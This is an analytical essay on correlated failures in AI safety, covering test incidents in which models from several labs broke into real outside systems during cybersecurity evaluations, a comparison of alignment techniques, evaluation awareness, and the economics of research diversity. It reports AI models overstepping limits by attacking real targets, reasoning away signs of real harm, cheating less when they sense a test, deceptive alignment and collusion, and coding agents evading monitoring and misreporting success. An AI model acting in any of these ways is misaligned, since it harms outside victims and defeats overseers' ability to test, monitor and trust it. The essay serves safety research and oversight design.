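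| Lab | How it found out | When the public found out | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July; fourth incident on 9 September | four incidents in seven runs |
| OpenAI | from Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | one real website exploited |
| Meta | from Irregular | by 7 August | one outside company breached |
| Google | from Irregular, late July | 18 September | three companies' systems entered |

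Constantin also dates all the incidents to May. That matches Google's account but not Anthropic's, in which the incidents began in January. 虎嗅网 wrongly blames one of Irregular's tests for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says that attack happened during an internal evaluation and that its case at Irregular was separate.

### One issue or several?

Irregular has consistently described the incidents as one problem. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026), the company called the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and declined to say whether other clients were affected. Google's case became public six weeks later.

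In August, Irregular published a postmortem that again gave no total. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Irregular's claim that the cases came from "a single evaluation scenario" and were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic's report contradicts the first part of that claim, because each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Irregular's description could fit the name clash, the only case the postmortem examined in detail. But the other incidents had different targets and unfolded differently, even if they all began with an unintended internet connection.

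Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". This seems right, and the difference affects how much harm people attribute to the fault. The labs' disclosures add up to nine cases: four from Anthropic, one each from OpenAI and Meta, and three from Google if each company it entered counts separately. Some of the nine may have hit the same organisation, since Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a real target that shared a fictional company's name. There may also be undisclosed cases.

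The companies also explain the fault differently. Anthropic calls it a misunderstanding with Irregular and accepts that both sides should have checked. OpenAI attributes it to a misconfiguration in the testing environment. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure, and says his company fixed the problem within a day. Even if so, nobody noticed the problem until about six months after the first known incident.

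### Would separate testers have helped?

A technology executive argues in TechRadar's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* that the industry relies on a small, concentrated and overstretched pool of evaluators. The Irregular case supports this in one respect, because four competing labs had the same fault as a result of using the same supplier. Anthropic says it uses outside partners partly because they offer a wider range of test environments than it could build alone. Hiring a partner makes one lab's tests more varied, but when four labs hire the same one, their tests also become more alike.

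Separate suppliers would not necessarily have reduced the total harm. Suppose a testing company has a 5% chance of leaving an environment open in a given year. If four labs share one company, all four have a 5% chance of being exposed together. If each lab has its own, equally careful company, all four will almost never be exposed together, but the chance of at least one being exposed rises to 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%. Either way, an average of 0.2 labs are exposed per year. Each break-in harms someone outside the labs, so spreading the same number of break-ins across more suppliers would not help the victims.

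The calculation would change if concentration itself made mistakes more likely. A small company serving four large labs may be short of time, and Lahav did mention time pressure. But he didn't say the number of clients caused it, and a newer company with one client might be less experienced and make more mistakes.

The labs' own checks also failed together. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Live monitoring by any of the four labs might have exposed the open connection months earlier, and each lab could have added it while still using Irregular.

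Sharing a supplier did help once somebody found the fault. Anthropic contacted Irregular, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about OpenAI's own case. With four unrelated suppliers, each lab would have had to find its own problem. The public benefited less from this speed, because Google took about seven weeks after hearing from Irregular to confirm its case.

Two other incidents that summer show that the wider problem did not depend on Irregular. In one, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face from an environment that OpenAI ran itself. In the other, the UK institute deliberately gave models internet access during tests to better match a real attacker's conditions. The institute told the models which networks they could attack but did not spell out how they could use the internet. OpenAI reports that the institute recorded 19 events that went beyond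 the test's limits, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 targeted a real open-source software project and its maintainers.

The three sets of tests therefore had different operators and different faults, but models exceeded the intended limits in all of them. The tests also shared features that replacing Irregular would not have changed, including reduced safeguards and tasks that reward persistence.

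Some evidence suggests that a different tester can do better. The UK institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after its test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. METR's initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that models had hacked outsiders (METR, 2026). These comparisons are weak because the testers ran different exercises and an initial scan can miss things, as Anthropic's did. But they suggest that how carefully a tester monitors its tests matters at least as much as how many labs it serves.

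### Misjudging the models

An open internet connection is fairly easy to check for, and having each tester guard against it differently adds little value. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them with the same conditions for all its partners, including isolation by default, a check of that isolation before every test, explicit limits in the prompt and live monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept working with Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*.

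It is much harder to check whether a model is safe, and Anthropic changed its assessment of these incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the environment was more at fault than the model's behavior. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the systems around it were simulated, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what the model believed. In September it withdrew that interpretation. It now thinks the models showed biased reasoning, explaining away signs that the systems were real, and pursued the task recklessly.

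Anthropic reached this conclusion using more than one method. It reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, although the model acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results from the incident without the rest of the transcript were much more likely to recognise that the results came from real systems. Analysis of the model's internal activity weakly supported the idea that its statements did not always match its internal state.

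Other companies' explanations resemble Anthropic's first one. OpenAI wrote that its model had mistaken a real website for part of the simulation. Google called its model's behavior appropriate, and Lahav blamed the configuration, not the models. They may be right about their own cases, since the models and transcripts were different and Gemini stopped by itself. But if they relied mainly on what the models wrote, they could all be making the mistake that Anthropic later admitted. Using different contractors would not fix that correlated error in judging models.

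Evidence from the UK incident also points to differences between models. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes reviews that Anthropic and the UK institute published in October. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0–13%. If the environment alone had been responsible, the rates should have been similar. Anthropic says its pre-release testing of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment this severe. One reason was that Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

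Anthropic also checked whether its current monitors would have caught the first three incidents it reported. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught two but missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Classifiers that Anthropic uses to block cyberattacks in a released model would have stopped all three. This was a small test by the company that built the monitors, but it is a direct example of one kind of check catching what another missed.

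For this purpose, the different checks have to cover the same model. If Google had used a different testing company from Anthropic, neither lab's model would have received a second check. A second check is also more useful if the tester can collect its own evidence.

METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work shows why access to evidence matters. In March 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and warned that similar behaviors might have gone undetected. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By then, an early version of the same model had broken into outside systems during a test, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. The break-in did not contradict the model's record in public use, since it happened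 before release and without the usual safeguards. But it was relevant to METR's assessment, and neither METR nor Anthropic knew about it at the time.

METR has since gained much wider access. Anthropic agreed to let it investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, during which it can interview employees and read transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents happened. In October, Anthropic also gave six METR researchers employee-level access to assess its risks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell welcomes the step but argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. METR's report of 5 November covered the speed of Anthropic's AI development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is separate from the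 incident investigation. One small nonprofit has now produced several of the most detailed outside reviews of Anthropic, and few other outsiders have enough access to notice if it made a mistake.

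## Do different alignment techniques and tests fail under the same conditions?

Different alignment methods can depend on the same assumption. Training a model on people's ratings and having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge both require people to be able to tell good answers from bad ones. If people can't do that for some task, both methods may fail on it, and switching to another base model or testing company would not help.

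### Safety in layers

Engineers usually deal with unreliable safeguards by using several, so that the others still work when one fails. This is called defence in depth. In James Reason's "Swiss cheese model", each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. AI labs have adopted the idea. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated environments for research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use; and further protections after release.

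Combining alignment techniques works only if they fail under different conditions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, their combined failure rate is 10%, which is worse than the single technique's 1%.

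Dung and Mai therefore think researchers should often prefer a less reliable second technique if it fails under different conditions from the first, just as two crude but independent tests can miss fewer dangers than two refined tests with correlated errors. This assumes that either technique would be enough by itself and that the lab can use both.

### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques that aim to make AI systems safe through training or design:

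- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has people rate a model's answers and makes highly rated behavior more likely.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has another AI model do the rating, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training has a more capable model learn from a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that it will surpass the supervisor.
- AI debate has two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend.
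- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process.
- Representation engineering looks for patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own.

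They then asked whether each technique would have a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven conditions. They argued from published work and ran no experiments.

Some techniques may have drawbacks, mostly lost performance, that developers are unwilling or unable to accept. Dung and Mai call these drawbacks the safety tax. The tax is acceptable for RLHF, which also makes models more useful, and fairly low for RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering. It is too high for Scientist AI, because such systems would probably be less capable than today's models for the foreseeable future, and for iterated amplification, because a person has to break up every task. It is unclear whether debate's tax is acceptable, since long exchanges and human judges are expensive, but AI judges or a small amount of debate training might be enough.

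AI may also become very capable or improve suddenly. RLHF then fails because people can't rate answers far beyond their own skills, and they may be unable to follow a debate between such capable systems. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training fail if a new model is too far ahead of the AI that supervises it. Representation engineering still works because it acts on whatever internal activity drives the behavior. Iterated amplification still works because the person who splits up the tasks controls what the AI learns. It is unclear whether Scientist AI would work, because a very capable system might develop goals anyway.

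A model may learn early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals, which researchers call deceptive alignment. This deception could cause RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training to fail. It could also cause representation engineering to fail, since developers apply it only after the model has acquired its abilities. Debate still works because the process can expose the deception, and Scientist AI still works because a system without goals has no reason to deceive.

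Collusion, in which AI systems cooperate against their supervisors, threatens RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and debate, since all three involve several AIs. RLHF avoids this problem by using human ratings, and collusion doesn't affect representation engineering. The risk to Scientist AI is unclear because developers might use it to guard another system.

Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior from one narrow task to unrelated situations, has occurred in models trained with RLHF. Dung and Mai expect RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and debate to be vulnerable too, because they rely on similar training. Representation engineering could probably suppress the internal features that cause it. Scientist AI and iterated amplification would not use ordinary pretraining, which produces those features.

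Judging a task may be hardly easier than doing it, which would undermine RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and debate, because all four depend on judging outputs. A model may also generalise dangerously, behaving well in training but not in new situations. Only Scientist AI avoids this problem, because it does not use alignment training. In representation engineering, for example, training on internal signals could teach a model to deceive more effectively.

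In the table, "fails" means that the technique may fail under that condition.

| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden abilities | Deceptive alignment | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | holds | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| RLAIF | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
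| Weak-to-strong training | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| AI debate | unclear | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Representation engineering | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |
| Iterated amplification | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | fails |

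### Which techniques overlap

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five of the failure modes in the table, all except the safety tax and collusion. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training also share collusion. All three techniques adjust a pretrained model using judgements of what it should do, so a lab gains little protection against those five failure modes by using all three. They are also the techniques developers can most easily afford.

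Of the seven conditions, dangerous generalisation is the only one under which both debate and representation engineering fail. Dung and Mai see this pair as a large opportunity and want more research on fitting debate into the usual way of training models. But representation engineering already holds under five of the other six conditions, so debate adds protection only against deceptive alignment. The case for the pair therefore depends heavily on the claim that debate still works when a model is deceptively aligned. The evidence for that claim is a set of mathematical results in which honest debaters win under idealised assumptions, and nobody has yet shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art model.

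Scientist AI and representation engineering share no failure modes, even if unclear cases count as failures. The difficulty is the safety tax, which Dung and Mai expect private labs to reject for fear of falling behind. They suggest that publicly funded projects could develop Scientist AI instead. They also think it is worth keeping some techniques in reserve, so that developers have another way to train models if, for instance, models begin to resist being shut down.

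### How reliable is the table?

The same two people judged all 49 cells, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. If other researchers filled in the table without seeing these answers, comparing the two sets would show which judgments are firm, but nobody seems to have tried this.

Counting shared failure modes also treats them as equally important, although some may be much more likely or more harmful than others. Dangerous generalisation overlaps with deceptive alignment, since Dung and Mai's example of the first is a model that learns to pretend to be honest in training. The safety tax is a different kind of problem, because it explains why developers might not use a technique, not why the technique would fail if they did.

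The table also considers one condition at a time. If a model is deceptively aligned and colludes with other models, representation engineering may fail because of the deception and debate because of the collusion, so the two safeguards could both fail without sharing a failure mode. The two conditions could easily occur together, since a model that hides its goals from its developers has a reason to cooperate with other models that do the same.

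A shared failure mode also doesn't show how strongly two techniques' failures correlate. Suppose a condition arises in 20% of cases and two techniques can fail only when it does. If each fails in half of those cases, independently of the other, the correlation between their failures is 0.44. If each fails in a tenth of them, it is 0.08. Both pairs would look the same in the table. Researchers can measure such correlations for existing safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measures them for several jailbreak defenses around one model, and attributes 71% of the association to some harmful behaviors being easier to elicit than others.

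The text and the table also disagree in three places. For iterated amplification, Dung and Mai warn in the text that AIs working on different parts of a task might deceive or collude, but the table lists both failure modes as absent. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and Dung and Mai can no longer recommend it as one of the two techniques with the fewest. For Scientist AI, growing abilities are a failure mode in the text but are marked as unclear in the table.

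The third disagreement affects Dung and Mai's favored pair, representation engineering and debate. A later passage implies that representation engineering is not prone to dangerous generalisation, in which case the two would share no failure mode. The table is probably right here, because it matches the passage explaining their reasoning about representation engineering. Even with these corrections, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training would share five failure modes, so that is the most dependable result.

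### Models that recognise a test

Dung and Mai left safety tests out of their analysis, but tests can share failure modes too. A behavioral test puts a model in a situation and records what it does. The result is evidence about real use only if the model would act the same way there. A model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may act differently. This can make many tests unreliable at once, regardless of who runs them.

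*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Depending on the model, a random test transcript scored as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

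These measurements shared a fault, because an earlier study had picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and put the same five to every model. Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model and found that a fixed set could understate awareness by up to 8 percentage points. The results would also depend on how many of the comparison conversations were written by Claude Opus 4.5, because all six models in one experiment judged its conversations to look the most like real use.

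A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about it unprompted. Developers try to measure whether models do this in their system cards. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for internal signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and letting that shape a choice. A judge model found a clear connection in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behavior. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

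Models often don't mention that they have recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Counting only these disclosures would have suggested that awareness was falling. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) accordingly measures both the ability of four models to tell tests from real use and their tendency to do so.

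At least one outside evaluator has refused to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Other evaluators have continued to publish results from models with the same ability.

### Better or worse behavior in tests?

Some evidence supports the worry that models behave better when they think someone is watching. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behavior, while adding awareness reduced it.

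A small experiment from November 2026 suggests the same for one new model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used an environment that tempts models to cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still exploited a flaw in an ordinary coding task that nobody had designed as a trap. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

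Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models in a test of whether a coding agent respects warnings with the same models in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a Spanish-language news report on the study by Infobae. The models wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

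The purpose that a model attributed to the test mattered more. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen checked this by changing what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases and real cases were only roughly comparable, and the sample of six models was small, but the experiment is better evidence of a cause than the correlations alone.

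Testers can't correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error depends on the model and on what the test looks like. If several organisations use tests that a model interprets in the same way, their results will probably be wrong in the same direction.

It's still unclear how much models' awareness of being tested distorts existing results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites one study in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. Another found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high awareness score is a reason to check a test's result against other evidence, but not enough reason to dismiss it.

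### Evidence that depends less on the model being unaware

Records of real use avoid much of the problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. But such records come too late to inform the decision to release a model, and a rare but catastrophic behavior may never appear in them. Hsu and Arnesen's figures for real use also show that models sometimes suspect a test when there isn't one.

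Labs can get some of the same evidence before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, uses anonymised conversations with an earlier model to examine how the new model would respond. This makes a test more realistic, but Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledges a model may notice inconsistencies in simulated tool output. Newer models may also recognise that an environment is artificial when earlier models did not.

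Another approach is to check whether a test's results predict how the model behaves in use. A test that predicts this reliably is useful even if the model recognizes it as a test. OpenAI built tests from failures it saw in a model during internal use, and says that doing better on them led to safer behavior in production. This is a company's report on its own tests, but others could check it if they had access to the data. OpenAI has also begun to directly track the gap between tests and real use.

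Test awareness is less of a problem for tests of what a model *can* do than for tests of what it *tends* to do, at least when the model succeeds. If a model completes a dangerous task without cheating, it has the ability, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it may have underperformed deliberately. Bad behavior in a test of tendencies is also ambiguous. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

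Measurements of a model's internal activity don't require the model to be unaware that it is being tested, or to say what it has noticed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Internal methods also fail in their own ways, as the trouble with sparse autoencoders shows, and Dung and Mai think a deceptive model could trick representation engineering. But a fault in an interpretability tool is unlikely to coincide exactly with a model's misreading of a test, so an internal measurement and a behavioral test together provide better evidence than two behavioral tests. Li and colleagues think the strongest argument for adding internal methods is the limits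 of asking models directly. Outside testers usually can't use internal methods on closed models, because they don't have the weights.

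## Why do research groups converge, and would they diversify without a push?

Dung and Mai want more researchers to work on safety techniques that fail in different ways from the leading ones. Whether funders need to push for this depends on what researchers would choose on their own. Economists and philosophers of science have modeled that choice since the 1980s, and a small example shows the main difficulty.

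### Four researchers and two methods

If n of four researchers working on the same problem use method A, its chance of success is 0.8n/(n + 1). That chance is 40% with one researcher, 60% with three and 64% with four, so each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

Now suppose one of the four switches to method B, which gives a single person a 20% chance of success. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the group fails only when both do, which happens 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. The group's chance rises from 64% to 68%.

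The switch also benefits the researcher who makes it, if each successful method earns its own credit, split equally among its users. Staying on A then brings an expected credit of 64% / 4 = 16%, while switching to B brings 20%, so no outside push is needed.

But B may lack the shared software, data and trained models that A's users rely on. Suppose this lowers B's chance to 15%. The group would still gain from the switch, since 1 − 0.4 × 0.85 = 66%, but the researcher would give up 16% for 15% and so stays on A. With these numbers, the switch benefits the group if B's chance is above 10%, but benefits the researcher only if it is above 16%. Between the two, all four stay on A and the group does worse than if one had switched.

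The result depends on how credit is shared. If there is only one prize, and the two methods split it when both succeed, a researcher with a 20% chance on B can expect 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 14% of it. This is less than 16%, so even the better version of B attracts nobody.

### Does competition spread researchers out?

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that scientists' ambition can diversify research as a funder might. He imagined chemists who know two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule and agree that one is more promising. If each chemist simply picks the more promising method, they all pick the same one. They then never find the structure if only the other method could have worked.

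In a neighboring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize. Each of them divides a method's chance of success by the number of people using it, which makes a crowded method less attractive. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances the two methods would have with unlimited people. If both methods respond quickly to extra effort, the number of prize-seekers on the first method settles near

n* = p₁N / (p₁ + p₂)

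where N is the total number of chemists. With 30 chemists, p₁ = 60% and p₂ = 30%, 20 chemists use the first method and 10 use the second. Kitcher assumes that both methods can't be right, so their chances add. In one version of his model, n people using method i have a chance of pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly the method responds. If k is 0.5, the prize-seekers find the structure 89.8% of the time. The best possible split would achieve just under 90%, and putting everyone on the more promising method would achieve 60%.

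In the main model of Dasgupta and Maskin's *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987), two teams each choose a project. Projects that are more alike are more likely to succeed or fail together, and unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produced it takes the whole reward. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that, under these assumptions, the teams choose projects that are too highly correlated. A second version, in which each project either succeeds or fails, gives the same result without assuming that the winner takes the whole reward.

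Competing teams stay on the same method because the benefit of switching goes to the rival. Suppose two teams use the same method, which has a 50% chance of working for both and otherwise fails for both. They split the prize if they both succeed, so each expects 25% of it. One team could switch to an unrelated method with a 30% chance of working. This would be better for society, since the chance that at least one team succeeds would rise from 50% to 65%, but the switching team's expected share would fall to 22.5% while its rival's would rise to 42.5%.

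Dasgupta and Maskin concluded that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". They based this on a model, without data on academics, and other models give different results. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (1986) analysed a contest for a patent and found that neither society nor the firms had any preference for correlation as such. In Letina's *The road not taken* (2016), stronger competition increases the variety of projects, and a merger reduces it. So neither "competition makes research too uniform" nor the reverse is a general law.

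A second result is also worth more in safety research than in a patent race. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that repeating a discovery adds nothing, but they explicitly set aside independent confirmation. If a second team uses a different method and also finds that an AI model is not deceiving its users, that result is valuable to a lab deciding whether to release the model. A system that mainly rewards being first would undervalue such confirmation, so I expect the gap between private and social benefit to be wider in safety testing than in Dasgupta and Maskin's model.

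### Why nobody wants to leave first

Kitcher's prize-seekers do worse when a method yields little until enough people are working on it. Suppose the same 30 chemists are all using the first method, but each method now needs nine people to reach its full potential and one person alone achieves very little. Each chemist has a 2% chance of the prize. By Kitcher's formula for this case, a chemist who switched alone would have a 1% chance, so no one has a reason to switch first, even though three who switched together would have about 2.6% each and others would then gain by joining them.

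Kitcher's remedy is a little local autocracy, in which a lab director can move a whole group at once. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) likewise argues that a good division of effort depends on institutions inside and outside science, not only on something like an invisible hand.

Shared tools can have the same effect as a critical mass. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own judgement or a more accurate shared ranking. Using the ranking can be the best choice for each firm whatever the other does, even when both would do better if neither used it.

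To see why, suppose a ranking is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well using the ranking or its own judgement. The firm would do better still if the rival also used its own judgement, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best applicant behind. Both firms would therefore be better off without the ranking. If the ranking were very slightly more accurate, each firm would have a reason to adopt it, but the improvement would be too small to make up for what they lose when both do.

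The proof requires that a firm hiring second do better against a less accurate rival. It also requires that, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the first name on either list be better on average than the second name on that list. The second firm then does better to rank the remaining applicants itself than to take the next name from the list its rival used. But if the shared ranking is accurate enough, both firms gain from using it.

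This applies only partly to AI safety, because two safety teams can use the same finding, whereas two firms can't hire the same person. The closest parallel is probably the choice of what to investigate. If two teams use the same tool to rank an AI model's suspicious behaviors, and avoid duplicating each other's work, the second team investigates the second item on the list. The hiring model doesn't show that two teams are worse off merely because they interpret an AI model with the same sparse autoencoders.

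In these models, researchers are least likely to diversify by themselves when an alternative needs several people or new tools before it can compete. Sparse autoencoders fit this pattern, since a few insiders could test them against linear probes they already had. It would be much harder for a few insiders to start work on Scientist AI, the proposed system without goals of its own, because one researcher can't build a rival to today's models.

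### Giving up on a rival too soon

Researchers may also abandon a good alternative because early results were unlucky. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, modeled this in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes and tests his models.

A group of doctors has an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. The doctors know only that the new drug's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better, then updates on the results, including those from colleagues they share data with. They learn nothing from the old drug's results, because they already know its rate. If a run of bad luck leads all the doctors to drop the new drug, they get no more evidence about it and never correct the mistake.

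When all doctors see each other's results, one misleading batch can quickly lead them all to abandon a new drug. If each doctor hears from only two others, somebody is more likely to keep using the drug long enough for later results to correct the misleading ones. Zollman found that poorly connected groups were slower but more often right. Stubborn initial beliefs gave similar protection. But groups with both stubborn members and few connections never reached agreement, so diversity helps when it is *transient*, with rival approaches lasting only until somebody has tested them properly.

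Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with other numbers and found that poor communication helped only in a narrow range. For ten doctors, the benefit was under two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, fully connected groups reached the right answer 99.12% of the time, in 20 rounds on average. Groups connected in a ring were always right but took 1,977 rounds.

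The benefit was largest for small groups that collected little data and compared options of nearly equal quality. Some safety research resembles this, such as when a few teams look for a rare misbehavior and see it only a handful of times. But Rosenstock and colleagues stress that nobody knows which real communities the models describe. They also point out that it would be odd to share less data when data are scarce. They would rather have some researchers keep investigating the less promising option, or have the field demand more evidence before it drops an option.

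So the part of Zollman's argument that still holds supports keeping dissimilar approaches going, but gives little reason to keep research groups from talking to each other. A period of diversity was needed in all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things that help groups solve problems, including inertia and noisy communication, work by prolonging such a period. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, people who copied any solution better than their own could outperform people who always copied the best one.

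The standard historical example has not held up well. Doctors long believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that the main cause was a bacterium. On the usual account, researchers had abandoned the bacterial theory because of a famous 1954 study, in which Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people after using a method unsuited to detecting the kind that causes ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that the theory had already lost its following by the time he published.

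Radomski and colleagues point to several other causes. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others couldn't replicate their results. Treatments that reduced acid, including surgery on the nerve that controls its release, seemed to work. The field did give up on the right idea, but the spread of one mistaken result doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Radomski and colleagues suspect that better examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find.

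### Has AI research narrowed?

The best-known measurement of diversity in AI research is now dated. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) classified AI papers on a large preprint site by topic and tracked the mix over time. It found that diversity had stagnated in the preceding years. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers and had more influence. Company researchers specialized in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, the ethical implications of AI, and applications such as health.

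Klinger and colleagues explain the pattern with some of the same mechanisms as the models. Developing a technology costs a lot at first and little afterwards, and a popular design attracts skills, software and hardware that make it more popular still. Luck also matters, since researchers had worked out many of the ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s, but the methods became practical at scale only in the 2010s, partly thanks to chips developed for video games. They also review an economic model by Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology even when society would benefit from preserving an alternative.

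Both sides can cite this history. Deep learning became dominant because it worked, and today's leading AI systems are still built on it, so forcing the field to spread its effort evenly in 2015 would probably have slowed it down. But deep learning could become dominant only because a minority of researchers had kept working on it through decades when it accomplished little.

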